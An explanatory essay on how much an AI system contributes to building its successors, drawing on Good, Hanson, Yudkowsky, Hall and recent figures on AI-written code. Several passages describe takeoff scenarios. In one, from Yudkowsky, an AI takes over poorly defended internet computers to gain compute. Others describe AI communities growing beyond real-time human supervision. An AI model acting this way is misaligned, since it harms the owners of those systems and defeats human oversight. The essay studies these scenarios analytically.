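# How much one AI system adds to AI progress compared with everyone else's work

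## What does it mean for one AI system to contribute to progress?

AI companies use their existing AI systems to help build new ones. The systems write code, run experiments and check results, so the next system arrives sooner or turns out better than it would have otherwise. Computer scientists, philosophers and economists have written about this loop since the 1960s, mostly because it might reinforce itself, with each better system giving more help in building the next. The strength of this effect depends on how much of each improvement comes from the AI system and how much from everything else, including researchers, chips, other laboratories' published methods and the economy that pays for all of it.

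A *parent system* is an AI system that helps to build a more capable *successor*, and the *generation time* is the time between the two. The *project* is the company or team that builds a given system, including its staff and computers. The *outside world* is everyone else, including rival laboratories, universities, suppliers and the rest of the economy. All of them depend on a *division of labour*, in which many specialists split up the work and rely on one another's output. *Takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, and people call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes.

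### Good's argument

The best-known account of a self-feeding loop is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician I. J. Good (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind.

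Good (1962) gave an earlier, more down-to-earth version in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton, educating it, teaching it how it was built, and then asking it to design a larger and far more economical machine. He said "explosive" development would follow, by which he meant progress "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science".

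Both versions describe a single round of design. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) spells out that the round repeats, which Good left implicit. The first system creates a second, which creates a third, and each is better at AI research than the one before.

Another gap matters more here: Good compared the machine with any one person, but machines come from the joint work of thousands of people who use instruments, suppliers and each other's results. A machine could outperform each of those people individually and still add only modestly to what they achieve together. Good's own paper describes many other contributors. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be very expensive and doubted that anyone would find the money before it existed. He thought many people would have to talk big, and others build small, before it even reached the drawing board. Until then,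 he thought, the best intellectual work would probably come from people and machines in close partnership. He also argued that a machine that refused to design its own replacement could still improve itself by acquiring new equipment, which somebody would have to make.

None of this refutes Good, but his word "unquestionably" depends on the machine's share of each gain, which he never estimated. If the other contributors carry on as before, doubling the machine's usefulness speeds progress up by about one per cent when it supplies a hundredth of each gain, and nearly doubles the pace when it supplies nearly all of it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, add that an intelligence explosion may not follow even after AI takes over all of the research, because new ideas may become harder to find or the self-improvement loop may run short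 of some other input.

The loop is usually called *recursive self-improvement*, but writers use the term differently. In *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reserve it for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. Ord uses it for everything from cases where humans still do almost all the work to cases where AI does all of it. The broad sense, a loop in which AI systems help to improve AI systems whatever share of the work humans still do, is the useful one here. The narrow sense sets the system's share of the research at 100 per cent by definition, when that share is what we need to find out.

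*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving AI agents, also distinguishes getting better at tasks from getting better at producing improvements. A system can do the first without the second. Good's machine excels at designing machines because he defined it as excelling at everything. For any system short of that, someone has to check separately whether it is good at AI research.

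### Four measures

There are at least four reasonable ways to put a number on a system's contribution:

- **Share of tasks:** the fraction of the work that the system performs.
- **Loss on removal:** how much less the project would produce without it.
- **Elasticity:** the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent and the others stay fixed.
- **Speed-up factor:** how many times faster the work runs with AI help than without it. This can refer to research or to the growth of AI capability, and the two differ.

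Suppose a project has 1,000 researchers and its parent system makes each of them 20 per cent more productive. They do as much work as 1,200 researchers would unaided, so the speed-up factor for their work is 1.2. Without the system, output would drop from 1,200 to 1,000, a loss of 200 out of 1,200, or about 17 per cent.

The same system may write most of the project's code. Suppose researchers used to spend a fifth of their hours writing code, and the system now writes five-sixths of it without taking any of their time. A six-hour piece of research used to include 72 minutes of coding. The system saves 60 of those minutes, and doing six hours' work in five is the 20 per cent gain. So an AI can write 83 per cent of a project's code even though the project would lose only 17 per cent of its output without it.

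The gap arises because writing code is only part of research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments (which includes coding), running them, and analysing results. It proposes fourteen metrics for tracking how much of this work AI has taken over, but warns that no single metric tracks it perfectly.

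A system's share of tasks also depends on what one counts. Anthropic said Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, while the company's leaders had given a figure of 90 per cent or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. A capable system also increases the number of tasks that get done. In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes for one class of errors, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a human four years. Anthropic cites this as work that would not otherwise have happened. All such work counts towards the system's share of tasks, but it adds only the value of the fixes to what would be lost if the system were removed.

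Anthropic's other figures show how much the measures can differ within one company. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, while the median respondent in a March poll of 130 research staff estimated a fourfold gain in output. Anthropic thinks both numbers overstate the real gain. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, made a similar complaint about an earlier Anthropic staff survey, citing its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

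#### The next improvement

Removal compares output with and without the system, while elasticity measures how output responds to a small change in the system's present capability. The two measures can give very different results. Suppose the next version of the parent system is 10 per cent more capable on some agreed scale. If its benefit to each researcher grows in proportion, from 20 to 22 per cent, the project's output rises by 1.7 per cent, from 1,200 to 1,220, and the elasticity is about 0.17. If the improvement instead lets the system run experiments unattended, the benefit might jump to 30 per cent. Output would then rise by 8.3 per cent, to 1,300, and the elasticity would be about 0.83. If the researchers already get everything they can use out of the present version, the elasticity is zero. In all three cases, removing the present version would reduce output by 17 per cent.

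Elasticity is the more relevant of the two for Good's argument, because an explosion depends on how much each further improvement adds. Cunningham and colleagues therefore use elasticities to state the condition for *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up even if human staff, chips and other outside inputs stop growing. But capability has no natural unit, and an elasticity of 0.17 on one scale becomes a different number on another, so an elasticity means little unless its scale is given.

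#### From faster work to faster progress

The speed-up factor is easy to misread, although it looks like the simplest measure, because a gain in researchers' productivity produces a smaller gain in AI progress. Research also needs *experimental compute*, the computing power used for research trials rather than for the final training of a released model. Suppose that one per cent more work by researchers yields 0.4 per cent more research progress, and that the rest depends on experimental compute. Making the researchers 1.2 times as productive then makes research about 1.08 times as fast.

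Research is only one source of capability. Better methods raise *algorithmic efficiency*, which is how little computing a given level of capability requires, but projects also get more capable systems by training on more chips. To use invented numbers, if each source accounts for half of the growth, research that runs 8 per cent faster makes capability grow only about 4 per cent faster. Gains generally shrink in this way. Cunningham and colleagues note that the gain in research output tends to be smaller than the gain on the human tasks, because labour is only part of what research uses.

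### Shares that add up to more than 100 per cent

The 17 per cent is the output the project would lose without the system, not the system's share of a total in which everyone else contributed the other 83 per cent. Losses measured this way can add up to more than 100 per cent. Removing the researchers might reduce output to nothing, because nobody would be there to choose goals or judge results, and removing the chips certainly would. If both losses were total, the three would add up to 217 per cent. If the project later reorganised so thoroughly around the parent system that work stopped without it, they would add up to 300 per cent.

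Economists call inputs *complements* when more of one achieves little without more of the other. We can correctly credit each complement with the same output. But when inputs can replace each other, each may get no credit. If a project runs two equally good models and either could do the whole job, removing just one doesn't reduce the output. The two losses therefore add up to zero, even though the models together may do a great deal.

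This is why two people who agree on all the facts about a laboratory can draw different conclusions from them. One may conclude that the laboratory would achieve nothing without its AI, and the other that the AI would achieve nothing without the laboratory.

Elasticities, by contrast, sum to exactly one if doubling every input doubles the output, so each can be read as an input's share of the whole. Cunningham and colleagues also use a standard result that makes elasticities measurable in principle. A project that minimises its costs will shift money between inputs until the last dollar spent on each buys the same amount of extra research. At that point, each input's elasticity equals its share of spending. If such a project spends 60 per cent of its research budget on experimental compute, 30 per cent on staff and 10 per cent on running copies of its parent system, then running the parent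 system 1 per cent more yields about 0.1 per cent more research.

That figure is for more copies of the same system. To account for better copies, Cunningham and colleagues use an exponent, usually written γ (gamma), for how much a rise in capability counts compared with an equal percentage rise in the number of copies. The elasticity of research effort with respect to capability is γ times the share of spending that goes on running the system. If γ is 0.3, the top of the range they derive from older studies for their chosen capability scale, and the spending share is 10 per cent, the elasticity is 0.03. They found no published data on the companies' actual spending shares.

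Spending shares have two weaknesses as a measure of contribution. First, they describe only the effects of small changes. The imaginary project spends a tenth of its budget on the parent system but might stop without it. Second, they leave out whatever the project gets for free, such as published papers and open-source software, which are a good part of what the outside world supplies.

### The limit set by the remaining work

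Suppose the parent system takes over 80 per cent of the work, measured in the hours people used to spend on it, and does its part instantly. The remaining 20 per cent takes as long as before, so a job that needed 100 hours now needs 20, a fivefold speedup. The speedup can't exceed that, however fast the system does its part.

Computer scientists call this rule Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. If 80% of the work is automated and becomes ten times faster, the whole becomes about 3.6 times faster. If the automated part becomes a hundred times faster, the whole becomes about 4.8 times faster, and no further speed-up of that part can raise the figure above 5. Anthropic reports that it has already seen this effect, with human review of code becoming a bottleneck once Claude was writing large amounts of it.

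The four measures give an odd combination of results at this limit. The system does 80 per cent of the work, removing it would cut output by 80 per cent, the speed-up factor is five, and the elasticity with respect to the system's speed is zero. Most of such a project's pace comes from its parent system, yet a faster parent system would not speed it up at all.

Something similar happens with the compute needed for training. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training method that requires two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If the two start out using equal amounts of compute, overall efficiency can at most double. Once the improvable process uses a ninth as much compute as the other, it accounts for a tenth of the total, and a further one per cent improvement in it raises overall efficiency by only 0.1 per cent. They expect this kind of arrangement to produce growth spurts,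 in which fast progress stalls until AI starts to help with the other process too.

The five-times limit assumes a fixed list of tasks, but a successor may take on more of them. If it takes over half of the remaining work, so that it does 90 per cent of the total, the limit rises from five to ten. Each further halving of the leftover work doubles the limit again, so automating the last few tasks raises it far more than automating the many before them. Anthropic argues optimistically that even if Claude never learns to choose research directions well, humans could spend most of their time on that choice, which makes up a single-digit percentage of the work. If that share is 5 per cent, the limit from human work is twenty times. However, waiting for experiments to finish also counts as leftover work, and delegating more tasks doesn't shorten the wait.

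### One copy, one model or one company

"A single system" can mean three things, and the system's contribution ranges from almost nothing to everything depending on which meaning a writer uses.

The smallest thing "one AI system" can mean is one running copy of a model. Chan and colleagues point out that a company could run many copies of an automated researcher in parallel, as long as it has the computing power. Suppose 10,000 copies produce the benefit in the worked example, which equals the work of 200 extra researchers. Each copy then accounts for a fiftieth of a researcher's work. The project would lose nothing if one copy were removed, because it could start another.

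The second meaning is all copies of the model together, and the 17 per cent applies to this one. Counting them as one system is reasonable because they share the same trained model, and what improves one improves them all. Good wrote in 1962 that machines that communicated tightly enough could act as a single machine, and that whether there was then one or several would be "a matter of definition". The model also needs software around it that gives it tools, memory and a workflow. Liu and colleagues call this software the harness and count it as part of the agent, but not the tasks or surroundings. They also distinguish what improves from who drives the improvement, which helps to avoid the common mistake of crediting the system when engineers have made it better by rewriting the harness.

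Even when the whole model is removed, the loss depends on what the project would use instead. If a rival sells a system that would raise productivity by 18 per cent, the project falls only from 1,200 to 1,180, a loss of under 2 per cent. The 17 per cent loss applies only if the researchers go back to working without AI.

In its broadest sense, "one system" means the company that runs the copies, including its staff, chips and money. All of the company's output then counts as the system's by definition. The claim that "one system" might outpace the rest of the world is far easier to defend for a company than for a model, because the company includes a sizeable part of the human division of labour. In the sense that matters for Good's argument, a parent system is the model with all its copies and its harness, while the people and the computers belong to the project.

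The quantity left to estimate is how much sooner the successor arrives, or how much better it is, because the parent system worked on it, compared with what the project's staff and computers and the outside world would have achieved anyway. Good's intelligence explosion needs many rounds, so it matters just as much whether that proportion grows from one generation to the next.

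## Why might the existing economy do most of the work?

People have always used tools to make better tools, and the gains have mostly spread through whole economies instead of staying with one inventor. A parent system may be one more contributor to this process and depend on everyone else for most of what it needs. Its share of each improvement could then be small even if it were very capable. The economist Robin Hanson has made similar arguments since the 1990s, and other writers have added arguments about trade, companies and unwritten know-how.

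### A company that improves its own tools

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects blog posts, mostly from late 2008, in which Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over whether one AI could rapidly outgrow everyone else. Hanson began with tools in general, saying that one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first when they improve the second. Aid can run in a circle, as when machine tools help make better engines, which help make better machine tools. If the circle is short and each tool helps the next one a lot, the whole set improves quickly.

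These bursts usually fade. Hanson counts at most three in human history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. In *Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson (1999) writes that the world economy doubled roughly every 200,000 years before farming, every thousand years before the industrial revolution, and every fifteen years over the last century or so.

Hanson then imagined a company called UberTool that asks a venture capitalist for money. It has found a set of tools that aid one another unusually well, and it plans to spend millions improving them. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep the main improvements for its own developers, who will use them to make further improvements. UberTool plans to stay closed until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of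 working.

The plan has the same structure as Good's intelligence explosion, with a company in place of the machine. Hanson argues that most people would find the company's plan absurd, so anyone who finds the AI version plausible should be able to explain how it differs.

Hanson also gave a real example, Douglas Engelbart, who invented the mouse and came closer to the UberTool plan than anyone else Hanson knew of. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools, and he then led a team that worked on this for years. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Engelbart never suggested that his team might take over the world, but Hanson thought the conditions for a runaway loop could hardly have been better. In the early 1970s Engelbart lost most of his funding and the team broke up. As far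 as Hanson could tell, the tools had never made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools.

This is a single case, and the lost funding makes it hard to interpret. The tools also helped with only part of an engineer's work, so Amdahl's law limited how much they could speed up the team, however good they became. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak. The case is therefore good evidence that a loop of mutually improving tools needn't lead to runaway improvement, but much weaker evidence about a loop in which the tool does most of the work.

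### Thousands of small insights

Hanson argues that most tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as key ideas, and that these insights usually accumulate from a large community of people who build and use the tools. So he doesn't think Engelbart failed because he missed a few key ideas, and he doubts it would have made much difference if Engelbart had travelled forward in time and seen a demonstration of modern software. A small team that works in secret loses access to the insights of such a community.

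In a February 2010 post, "Is the City-ularity Near?", Hanson made the same point about cities. The land in and around New York was worth about $5.5 trillion in 2002, mainly because people wanted to be near the other people there. Anyone who could lead people to expect a similar city on another fifty-mile square of land would make trillions. Hanson imagines some geniuses who discover a deep mathematical theory of cities, design a city so good that everyone moves there, and spend the profits on a war machine. Nobody worries about this, he says, because nobody believes such a theory exists. Cities work well when people get many interdependent details right, so a complete redesign would probably go wrong, and Hanson thinks the same is true of minds.

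Hanson gave some evidence in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019. If progress came mainly from a few big ideas, a handful of papers should get most of the citations, but in every field the most-cited papers account for a fairly small fraction of the total. Hanson also recalled a record of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800, in which the largest jumps made up only a small part of the overall gain. The locomotive record is more relevant, since the citation evidence is rather indirect: citations measure attention, not how much an idea improved anything.

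The disagreement is mainly about how many pieces intelligence has. If there are only ten big pieces, one team might find the few that are missing, but no small team will do so if there are 100,000. Hanson said he could change his mind if he saw examples of single innovations that made a big difference to a system's performance, or evidence of important architectural differences between the brains of humans and other primates.

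Even a team that finds something big may not keep its lead. In the debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson said the best competitor gets further ahead of the rest when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and less far ahead when competitors need inputs from each other, use the same standards or can find out what the others are doing. He thinks farming and industry produced less lopsided winners than earlier transitions mainly because information had begun to leak more easily.

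### Trading instead of doing everything alone

*Dreams of Autarky* (autarky means self-sufficiency) describes a bias Hanson sees in many predictions about technology. People imagine space colonies, universal factories or AI systems that need little from the outside world, perhaps because human minds evolved in small, largely self-sufficient tribes. One example is the universal factory, a refrigerator-sized machine that could build anything from a design and a few chemicals. Control over individual atoms would directly reduce only the cost of the physical equipment used in manufacturing, which was about 5 per cent of GDP when Hanson was writing. Manufacturing as a whole was about 15 per cent, and making all of it cheap would also require automating quality control, waste management and error recovery, and fitting everything into one machine.

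Hanson argues that one small group could outgrow the world only if two conditions hold. Progress in the group's field must depend only on advances in that field, which the group can keep producing at will, and great progress in that field alone must be enough to dominate everything else. He wrote that the world had not yet seen a technology like this. Isolated groups become more capable over time, but groups that trade also improve and stay far ahead.

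The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall turned this into an argument about what a self-improving AI should do. He presented it in "Engineering Utopia", a workshop paper for AGI-08, a 2008 conference on artificial general intelligence. Kaj Sotala's 2017 blog post *Disjunctive AI scenarios* summarises the reasoning. While an AI works on better models of thinking to improve its software, the rest of the economy is developing them too. An AI that did everything itself would have to keep up with all of this work, so it would do better to concentrate on what it does best, sell the results and buy everything else it needs.

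The existing economy might do most of the work even if the AI is better than everyone else at everything. Suppose that a parent system and six outside firms all need equal numbers of programs and chip designs, each made to order for one buyer. In a week, the system can produce 12 programs, 4 chip designs, or a mixture, while each firm can produce 2 programs or 2 chip designs. The system is therefore six times as productive as any one firm at programs and twice as productive at chip designs.

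If nobody trades, the system spends a quarter of its week on programs and the rest on chip designs, and produces 3 of each. Each firm produces 1 of each. In the time it takes to make one chip design, the system could write 3 programs, while a firm could write only 1. Any price between 1 and 3 programs per chip design therefore benefits both sides. At a price of 2, the system writes 12 programs, keeps 4 and trades 8 for 4 chip designs. The firms make 12 chip designs, sell 4 and keep 8.

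| | No trade | Trade |
|---|---|---|
| Parent system | 3 programs, 3 chip designs | 4 programs, 4 chip designs |
| Six firms together | 6 programs, 6 chip designs | 8 programs, 8 chip designs |

Everyone ends up with a third more. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it depends on how much each side gives up to make something rather than on who makes it faster.

Trading at this price speeds up the system's progress but doesn't help it gain on the firms, since it makes half as much progress as they do with or without trade. A company with UberTool's ambitions might refuse to sell for that reason, but it would then make only three quarters of the progress it could have made by trading.

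The benefit of trade also depends on how big the system is compared with everyone else. Suppose it becomes a hundred times as productive while the firms stay the same. Without trade, it now gets 300 programs and 300 chip designs a week. Even if it buys all 12 chip designs that the firms can make, at the lowest price they would accept, it gets only 306 of each. Trade used to give it a third more and now gives it 2 per cent more. Hall's argument is convincing as long as the outside world grows at a comparable pace or sells things that the system can't make at all, but it doesn't show that either condition will continue to hold.

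### When AIs trade mainly with each other

Hall saw this problem himself. He thought a single AI would do best as a member of a community, but that a community of AIs could rival or exceed the whole human race fairly quickly. In his scenario, the community grows from the equivalent of 30,000 humans to about 5 billion in ten years, doubling roughly every seven months. He thought humans couldn't supervise it in real time.

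AIs might stop trading with humans because humans are slow. Sotala imagines a digital mind that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person. A task that seems to take an hour when it hires another digital mind would seem to take a month and a half when it hires a human. *Human-AGI Integration and Trade*, a page on the Alignment Forum, describes how AIs could end the remaining trade by gradually absorbing the knowledge and resources behind each thing they used to buy from people. Sotala notes that the speed advantage applies only to mental work, and that AIs might as well order manufactured goods from humans.

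Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, argued that unlimited self-improvement would require a whole community of AIs, each at the level of a research scientist, and that takeoff would be slower as a result. He took science as the best example of something that keeps learning without any apparent limit. A community can try many ways of thinking and eventually find one that fits, while an individual can get stuck in one.

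This argument could favour either the outside world or the single system, depending on where the community comes from. If many companies build its members, no one system does most of the work. But if the 30,000 are copies of one model, they count as one parent system, and Hall has described a single system that develops its own division of labour. Copies can specialise by working on different tasks with different information, but they may also share the same blind spots, which Hall thought a community would overcome.

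### Companies that already improve themselves

In a sense, machines have been helping to design better machines for decades. Magnus Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes a 2010 essay by the software engineer Ramez Naam, who argued that large groups of people working with computers are already superhuman intelligences. Naam's example was the chip maker Intel, whose engineers use computers to design processors. Better processors make those computers faster, so the engineers can run more detailed simulations and leave more of the work to software when they design the next processor.

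This feedback loop is real, but it hasn't led to runaway growth. Naam observed that Intel's growth had slowed in percentage terms, as had Google's growth in revenue, staff and servers. He concluded that growing systems also face negative feedback, which slows them down.

However, a company's growth is a poor measure of how fast its products improve. Processors improved exponentially for decades, and AI should be compared with the processors, not with Intel's revenue. The loop of chips helping to design better chips also depended on human engineers, whose number and speed didn't rise with each new chip. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2014), Brian Tomasik cites Hanson's observation that computers made engineers much more capable for decades, but chip progress didn't accelerate, because chips also became harder to design. This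 partly supports the Intel example, since AI research could get harder in the same way.

Vinding adds that even companies like Intel are a tiny part of the world economy, contributing modestly to it and depending on it entirely. He doubts that a lack of software engineers is the main thing holding back better machines. Even if it were, and a million times as many agents began writing software, the supply of hardware and energy would soon limit them. In a related essay, he imagines that everyone wakes up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Cars would go no faster and power stations would produce no more energy. People could then try to improve their machines, but many already reach 15 to 40 per cent of their maximum physical efficiency, so engineers could double it a couple of times at most.

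Vinding defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals of any kind, which depends on cars and power stations as much as on thinking. So for him, asking whether intelligence can explode amounts to asking whether the economy can. But building a successor to an AI system depends on much less of the economy, since its builders need chips, electricity, data and research but not faster cars. AI could therefore improve much faster than the economy as a whole, at least until one of those inputs ran short.

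An overlooked bottleneck can also be a reason to expect faster growth. A speaker on the podcast Epoch After Hours pointed out that if a limit has been slowing progress all along, removing it would give us growth we hadn't counted on, though we usually conclude from noticing such a limit that growth will be slower than we thought. His example was the slow communication between human brains. If AI systems can share results faster than people do, research may lose a constraint it has always had. Vinding is right that other limits will appear, but how much progress happens first depends on how far away they are.

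### Other people's tools and unwritten know-how

About fifteen people took roughly four years to build Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but they relied on tools that millions of other people had developed. Tomasik uses this example to answer the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that a project's own work could matter more than the outside world's greater research capacity, because most of that capacity isn't focused on the project's system. Tomasik adds that Watson was a much smaller leap than one that would let an AI take over the world.

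Vinding makes a similar point about AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind that reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and shogi within 24 hours of training. Many people had already spent years developing the algorithm and decades developing the hardware.

Both examples show how much any project inherits from earlier work. But the people who made Watson's tools had mostly finished before the project started, so it didn't have to wait for them. In a comment under Sotala's post, Vadim Kosoy made the same point about future AI, arguing that it will start with all the knowledge humanity has accumulated. How soon a successor arrives depends on how much *new* work the project needs from outside while it is building, which may be very little even if it inherits a great deal.

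The Watson example is more useful as a measure of effort. Building that quiz champion took 60 person-years, which raises the question of how many a far more general system would take. Tomasik thinks this is one of the main disagreements between people who expect a fast takeoff and people who expect a slow one. He regards the speed of digital minds and the ease of copying them as perhaps the best arguments for a fast takeoff. A human-level AI that thought 10,000 times as fast as a person might do the work of 10,000 engineers. Tomasik expects the world to have many more AI developers than that by then, though copies could outnumber them if there were enough hardware. He also notes that any rich group not too far behind could run fast copies of its own, so speed might accelerate everyone's progress without putting one project far ahead.

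The outside world also has knowledge that nobody has written down. Sotala quotes Vinding's examples, which range from turning the right knobs on an oil rig to reading people's faces. Vinding argues that nobody can deduce most of this know-how from a few principles. People learn it through trial and error, so to expand the economy, a system has to work with those who already have it.

In 2017, Sotala found the argument from tacit knowledge less convincing than he would have a few years earlier. He argued that tacit knowledge is essentially pattern recognition, and that AI was getting good at it. Computers already beat humans at recognising faces, and DeepMind's software had improved the power efficiency of Google's data centres by 15 per cent, although Google had already optimised them heavily. Sotala expected businesses to install more sensors and reorganise their work around AI, until much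 of the old know-how was obsolete.

His data-centre example also supports Vinding in one respect. DeepMind's system could learn from the data centres because Google owned them and supplied the measurements. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said DeepMind might ask Google for more sensors. A system that has to learn how an oil rig works needs permission and a lot of data from the rig's operator. It can learn this, but it will usually have to make deals with outside companies first, so it can't follow UberTool's plan of improving in secret.

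### Which premises have weakened since 2017

The argument holds only if progress requires many specialists whose know-how is hard to copy, and improvements come in many small pieces. The outside world must also keep pace with the leading system or keep selling it things it can't make.

AI progress since 2017 has most weakened the idea that progress requires many human specialists. Tomasik quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who argued that as knowledge grows, people have to specialise more, so a project needs a larger group to cover every field. That is true of people, who take years to learn each specialty. But a single language model now writes software, proves theorems and answers medical questions, and a project that needs another expert can start another copy. In 1999, Hanson expected software to become collectively much smarter than people long before anyone bothered to build a single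 program that could pass for a human in conversation, but single models can now do this.

Hall made a similar mistake in 2007, when he predicted that the first human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. Programming turned out to be one of the first skilled jobs that AI took on at scale, as Anthropic's figures for its own code show. This mistake matters more than most wrong forecasts because programming is part of building an AI's successor.

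Know-how has also become easier to copy. Sotala cited a rule of thumb that a system needed about 10 million labelled examples to match humans at a task. Language models learn from ordinary, unlabelled text and can often pick up a new task from a few examples. AI research suits them particularly well because so much of it is recorded in code, experiment logs and messages between colleagues. Vinding's argument is still persuasive for chip factories and power stations, where much of the skill lies in handling equipment.

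The evidence is mixed on whether AI progress depends on many small insights. Hanson compared a mind to a city whose details someone has to get right one at a time. But engineers build a modern AI model by writing a training procedure, not by designing the details by hand. The procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well, and one change to it can improve the model at thousands of tasks. However, the procedure itself has grown out of many people's small improvements, and the model learns its details from text that people in the outside world wrote.

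AI research has also produced at least one insight that looks big. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Hanson said this sort of innovation could change his mind about intelligence. But Google published the design, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. So the transformer is evidence against his view that progress comes in small pieces, though it supports his view that information leaks to competitors.

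In the 2019 interview, Hanson said human-level AI was probably at least a century away and that he would be very surprised to find a broadly experienced AI researcher who thought it was close. That forecast now looks wrong, but this doesn't refute his argument about the division of labour, because AI could arrive early and still get most of its improvements from the outside world. However, he based both the forecast and the argument on the idea that intelligence consists of a great many separate pieces, and we should trust that idea less now.

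The premise that the outside world keeps pace has held up best. Rival companies use AI in their own research, and suppliers can use it to design better chips and equipment. In the trading example, the parent system's gain from trade fell to 2 per cent when it alone became a hundred times as productive. If the six firms become a hundred times as productive too, trade still gives the system a third more than it could produce alone.

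## Why might one system outweigh everyone else?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Hanson's opponent in the 2008 debate, gave two main reasons why one AI might outgrow the rest of the world. First, an AI could improve its own way of thinking and so get better at finding further improvements, which no human inventor has been able to do. Second, most of these improvements would work only in the AI that made them, so nobody else would benefit from them. Such an AI could start as a minor contributor to its own development and end up doing almost all of it.

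### Improving the thing that does the improving

Natural selection improved animal brains for hundreds of millions of years, but better brains didn't improve natural selection itself. People then built up science and technology, which helped them discover more, but their brains stayed much the same. In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky argues that in both cases the optimiser (whatever searches for better designs) stayed roughly fixed while its product improved.

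An AI could break this pattern. Suppose its programmers ask it to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. This is an ordinary programming task, except that the AI itself uses such an algorithm. If it writes a better one, it can install the new version and start the next task with a better memory. Some people replied that humanity had been improving itself all along, but Yudkowsky thought an AI's self-improvement was different because inventing science doesn't rewire anyone's neurons.

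He explained the difference with a bond. If someone who earns $100,000 a year buys a bond that pays $500 a year and spends the interest, their total earnings still rise in a straight line, only slightly more steeply. If they instead keep using the interest to buy bonds, their investment grows exponentially. Mathematically, an amount that depends only on time, y = f(t), becomes one whose growth depends on how large it already is, dy/dt = f(y).

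The change is more dramatic if progress is already exponential. Yudkowsky imagined chip engineers who were software running on the latest chips. Suppose each doubling of chip speed takes the same amount of engineering work, and the first takes 18 months. The engineers then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes nine months and the third takes four and a half. An endless series of doublings would fit into three years. Yudkowsky said that the scenario wasn't realistic and that physical limits would prevent this, but he used it to show what a strong feedback loop looks like.

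Yudkowsky also proposed testing how strong a loop is by changing the product and seeing how much the pace of improvement responds. He guessed that if Intel's engineers in 2008 had received computers from 2018, they would have doubled chip speeds every 17 months instead of every 18, a gain of about 6 per cent from roughly a hundred times as much computing power. But if the engineers themselves ran on the chips, making the chips 64 times as fast would make progress 64 times as fast. On his guesses, the elasticity is about 0.01 for Intel and 1 for the imaginary engineers. This answers Naam's Intel example well, because it explains why decades of computer-aided chip design never led to runaway improvement.

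### Fizzle or runaway

Yudkowsky claimed that an AI working on itself should either soon stop improving or improve explosively. A program that optimises other programs can optimise itself once, run perhaps 50 per cent faster and then improve no further. EURISKO, an early AI program that rewrote its own rules of thumb, made a few further improvements before it stopped finding new ones. Yudkowsky thought these systems were too weak to find the next improvement, but that each improvement would help a strong enough system find more. Steady progress at a human pace would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he considered very unlikely.

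Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, compares an AI that improves itself with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. A chain reaction grows only if each neutron leads, on average, to more than one new neutron. In Chicago the average was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes because some of them emerged only after a delay. If they had all emerged at once, the same average would have doubled the number every tenth of a second. The speed of an AI's growth likewise depends on how much further improvement each improvement brings and how long that takes. Yudkowsky therefore expects an AI to rewrite its software or rent more computers before it waits for anyone to build a chip factory.

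More computers could also push k above 1. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that would need fifty years to make its planned changes, but then took over poorly defended computers on the internet or legally obtained ten thousand times as much computing power. Even if it then worked only ten times as fast, every later improvement to its code would apply to all the new hardware.

But progress could avoid both stalling and exploding under a much wider range of conditions than Yudkowsky suggests. Suppose a system's capability, y, grows at a rate proportional to its square root. Then dy/dt = √y, which gives y = t²/4 for a system that starts near zero. Ten times as much time yields a hundred times as much capability, so progress neither stalls nor explodes. Other kinds of diminishing returns have similar results. A loop of improvements that eventually stops can also achieve a lot first. If each improvement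 leads to another one 90 per cent as large, the total gain is ten times the first improvement.

Hanson objected that Yudkowsky's model was "extremely stark" and left out what even the simplest models of economic growth include. Yudkowsky didn't think equations could predict an AI's path. His evidence for strong returns came mostly from evolution. It took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and 1.8 million more to get to *Homo sapiens*, so better brains don't seem to have become harder to find. However, these times reflect how hard the problem was for natural selection, and engineers improving software may face quite different obstacles.

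Yudkowsky also said what would count against his view. He thought it possible but unlikely that programmers would push an AI smoothly up to ordinary human ability without the AI doing much of the work. That is close to what has happened with language models. He ruled out smooth progress of this kind continuing well past the smartest humans, so the next few generations of AI will be a harder test of his view.

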